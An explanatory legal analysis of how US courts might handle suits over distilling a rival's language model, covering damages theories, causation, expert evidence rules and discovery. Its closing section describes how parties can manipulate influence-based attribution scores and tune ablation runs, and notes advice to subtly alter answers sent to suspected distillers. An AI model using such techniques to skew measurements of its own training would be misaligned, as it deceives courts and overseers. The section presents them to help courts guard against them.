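When the owner of a teacher model sues the developer of a student model, the court may have to decide both whether the developer broke the law (liability) and how much it has to pay (damages). Under American law, an estimate of how much the teacher contributed to the student's capabilities is seldom necessary for liability but often matters a great deal for damages.

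| Claim | Liability requires | Money available | Use of a contribution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A binding agreement, a breach and usually some resulting harm | The owner's losses, and in rare cases the developer's profits | Linking the breach to lost sales |
| Trade secrets | Secret and valuable information, reasonable protection, and improper acquisition, use or disclosure | The owner's losses plus any further unjust enrichment, or a reasonable royalty | Estimating the time and money the developer saved |
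| Copyright | Ownership of original human expression, and copying of it | The owner's losses plus profits due to the infringement, or a fixed range per work | Separating those profits from the rest |

#### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the distillation they detected broke their terms of service. Account records or a good provenance test could prove the breach. It may be harder to show that the developer agreed to the terms, since it may have bought access through a proxy or bought transcripts from a data vendor.

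To recover substantial damages, the teacher's owner must show with reasonable certainty what it lost. It must show that the teacher data improved the student, that the improvement won customers, and that those customers would otherwise have paid the owner. A contribution figure supports only the first of these claims. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies adopt Chinese models for their cost and customisation as well as their near-frontier performance. A customer who chose a student for its price might have chosen it even if it had been somewhat less capable. In that case, the owner would not have lost the sale because of the teacher data, even if the data had greatly raised the student's score.

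Courts occasionally make a defendant give up the profits of a deliberate breach when ordinary damages would be inadequate. The contribution of the owner's model to the defendant's model would matter more in such a case, because the owner would not have to prove lost sales.

#### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an owner sue someone who used improper means to acquire information the owner kept secret. Toner says distillation could qualify if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security is more doubtful and calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs are trade secrets at all. The model's developer sells those outputs to anyone who pays, and the law permits reverse engineering.

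*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) would give the plaintiff some support. A federal appeals court held that a competitor who used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website might have misappropriated a trade secret, even though anyone could look up individual quotes. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate for protection than ordinary answers, because the developer tries to keep them from customers.

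If the plaintiff proves misappropriation, unjust enrichment may include the development costs that the defendant avoided. This is the contribution under replacement, measured in money with the student's score held fixed. For example, if a developer spent $5 million collecting and processing teacher data but would have needed $30 million to reach the same score lawfully, it avoided $25 million in costs. An analyst can't calculate that figure from an ablation's score difference alone, because they also need to know how much it would cost to make up the difference.

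Courts disagree about when a trade secret's owner can recover the development costs that a defendant avoided by using the secret. In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), the Seventh Circuit upheld a $140 million award based on avoided costs. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out a similar award of about $285 million, largely because the secrets had kept their value to the owner and an injunction had stopped the defendant from using them. An AI company that still sells access to the teacher model could face the same objection.

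#### Copyright

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. The owner of a teacher model will therefore usually struggle to claim copyright in text the model generated by itself. Commercial terms also often assign any rights in the outputs to the customer. An author whose own writing appears in the outputs would have a stronger claim.

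For claims that qualify, the rules on profits help the copyright owner, who has to prove only the developer's gross revenue connected with the infringement. The developer must then prove its expenses and show what part of its profits came from other causes. The developer, which holds the training records, therefore bears much of the burden of measuring the contribution. For some registered works, the owner can instead choose statutory damages, which don't strictly require a contribution figure. These are normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement.

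Courts have long accepted rough apportionments. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), the Supreme Court approved an award of 20 percent of the profits of a film that copied parts of a play, because most of the profits came from the actors and the production. A Shapley value would be more systematic, but no statute requires judges to use it, and it would divide up a benchmark score rather than profits.

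#### Decided and pending cases

The closest well-known ruling on training with a rival's material is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross trained a legal search tool on questions and answers based on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' competing service. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points, written by Westlaw's editors. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. The judge did not need to estimate how much the headnotes had improved Ross's tool. The Third Circuit heard an appeal in December 2025. Because the case involved text by human editors, it does not settle whether a company can claim rights in a model's outputs.

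No prominent lawsuit has tested these claims against a developer accused of distilling a rival's language model, although a recent or little-noticed filing may exist. Just Security wrote in early 2026 that developers accused of extracting capabilities had faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. It suggested that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, may be a more direct basis for criminal charges than trade secret law. These charges depend on how a company gained access to the system, not on how much its model improved, but they would be hard to enforce against people in China.

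### Causation when several sources were enough

American courts usually start with but-for causation, which treats an event as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This is a removal or replacement counterfactual. It can rule out every teacher when teachers overlap, because if either of two teachers would have been enough, neither is a but-for cause.

In the classic example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920), the court approved holding the railway liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. Under this rule, both teachers could count as causes of the student's capability. The more recent Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, drops the phrase "substantial factor" but reaches the same result by treating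 each sufficient cause as a factual cause.

The substantial-factor rule helps a court decide whether a teacher contributed, but not how much. A teacher could arguably be a substantial factor whether it accounts for 2 points or 20. The rule comes from the law of accidents and injuries, so a judge may not apply it to a contract or to a statute that uses different words.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta for copyright infringement over the use of their books to train its Llama models. Meta's lawyers cited an expert's finding that a single book changed a model's benchmark performance by less than 0.06 percent. That may be accurate, but thousands of books together could still matter a great deal. If the court had measured each book's share by the effect of removing it alone, every author's share could have been close to zero. The judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 on a different ground, that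 the authors had not shown harm to the market for their books.

Someone also has to decide which alternatives to the disputed teacher model count. Patent courts have faced a similar question when an infringer argued that it could have used a lawful substitute. In *Grain Processing v. American Maize-Products* (1999), a federal appeals court accepted a substitute that the infringer had not been using at the time, because it could readily have switched. By analogy, a developer accused of distilling Claude could point to an open-weight teacher that it had the right and the ability to use. It should not be able to reduce its liability by showing that it could have distilled another closed model in breach of another company's terms.

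Until the court chooses the alternative to compare against, two honest experts can measure different things. In the invented example with two teachers, they could defend contributions of 3, 4, 12 or 20 points. The choice is a legal question, and the judge should settle it before anyone runs an experiment.

### Admitting the evidence

In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, that it is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Judges often assess methods using factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, but a method doesn't have to satisfy all of them.

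| *Daubert* factor | Ablation | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The opposing expert can repeat the training runs. | Only retraining can test it, and most such tests have used small models or small removals. |
| Error rate | Repeated seeds and many test questions give an interval. | Nobody has established one for removing all of a teacher's data from a large model. |
| Standards | Good experimental practice is well known, but distillation cases have no official protocol. | Experts can choose different damping, curvature approximations and capability measures. |
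| Peer review | Ablations are routine in reviewed research. | Reviewed papers both develop and criticise the method. |
| General acceptance | Researchers widely accept it as a test of what an ingredient did. | Researchers dispute whether it can estimate a large group's total effect. |

A court would have strong grounds to admit a well-run ablation of the actual student, but weak grounds to admit an influence score offered as the teacher's exact contribution. Developers of influence scores have reported many correlations, but these don't give an error rate for the amount in dispute. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, removing the highest-scoring examples often changed a behaviour no more than removing random ones, which would be damaging in cross-examination.

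However, courts should not admit an experiment just because it is called an ablation. A comparison with one seed, the wrong starting checkpoint or no later reinforcement learning could mislead a jury as badly as an influence score. An ablation may also be accurate but irrelevant. If the law bases damages on the developer's savings over a lawful alternative, an experiment that only removes the teacher data does not measure those savings. *Daubert* requires expert evidence to fit the issue in the case, so a judge could exclude the experiment.

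Experiments on small stand-in models will probably cause the most argument, because few plaintiffs can afford to retrain a leading model. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the plaintiff had developed lung cancer after working around chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony because the gap between the data and the conclusion was too great. An expert who extrapolates from a 1-billion-parameter model to a trillion-parameter one should expect the same objection. The best answer would be to run the ablation at several sizes and find a steady effect.

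American courts have no leading decision on whether an ablation or an influence score is admissible to prove how much one model gained from another's outputs. Judges will therefore have to apply the general rules of evidence, and early rulings could differ.

#### Proposed Rule 707

A separate proposal, Rule 707, would let a court admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness only if the evidence met the reliability requirements that Rule 702 sets for experts. It exempts simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 16, 2026. Given the remaining steps and the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 1, 2027.

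Proposed Rule 707 would probably make little difference to a well-prepared distillation case. A party that offers an influence score will almost certainly need an expert to explain it, so Rule 702 would apply anyway. Rule 707 would matter more if a party tried to introduce the output of an automatic provenance test without an expert. That party would then have to show that the test was reliable and report how often it wrongly flagged unrelated models.

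### Access to the training data and checkpoints

A plaintiff cannot run an ablation, the best experiment, without the defendant's records. It would need the starting checkpoint, the training data and code, and whatever the later stages require. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side request relevant material before trial and inspect, copy, test or sample it. The plaintiff should also ask for the results of the developer's own experiments, which may already contain the comparison.

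The judge has to weigh the value of each request against its burden. Repeating R1's training from its base model would cost little relative to a dispute over hundreds of millions of dollars, but repeating a long reinforcement learning stage for a much larger model could cost more than the case is worth. It is also unsettled whether a right to test existing material includes a right to train a new model with it. The parties could agree on a smaller experiment, or the judge could appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 to run it on the defendant's computers.

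The *New York Times* copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows that plaintiffs can get access to a developer's training data. OpenAI let the plaintiffs' experts search the data on dedicated machines under confidentiality rules. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers said that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the experts' work. A plaintiff in a distillation case should therefore ask early for copies and a preservation order, especially since developers routinely delete old checkpoints to save space.

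Owners of teacher models also have records to preserve. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the text less useful for training. The altered answers may contribute much less to the student model's capabilities than normal outputs would, and their contribution is possibly negative. The defendant's expert would therefore need to know which answers the owner had changed and when.

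Access is harder to get from a developer in China, because the country's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts without official approval. American judges can still order a company to produce the data, and can penalise a refusal by treating disputed facts as established or telling the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable. The court might then accept a plaintiff's estimate of the contribution even though no one has measured it.

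### Manipulated scores

Even with full access, an investigator may get an attribution score that has been manipulated. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri showed in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) that someone who controls a model's training can systematically distort its influence scores. They worked with simple classifiers, so the result suggests but does not prove that the same would work on a large language model. In a distillation case, the accused developer would have the opportunity and a reason to lower the teacher's score.

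The people who supply the data can also manipulate attribution scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) examined systems that pay data owners according to these scores. In its tests on image and text models, altered data raised an owner's payment by 185 to 643 percent. A company that expected to sue could similarly benefit by producing outputs that earned high scores without helping the student much.

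A court can reduce these risks by having the parties record digital fingerprints of the data and checkpoints at the start. It can also have them agree on a method then, so that each side is less likely to pick the one that suits it. An independent expert should then recompute the scores and check the largest ones by retraining. Ablations need similar supervision, because a developer could make its teacher look unimportant by tuning the run without teacher data more carefully than the run with it.
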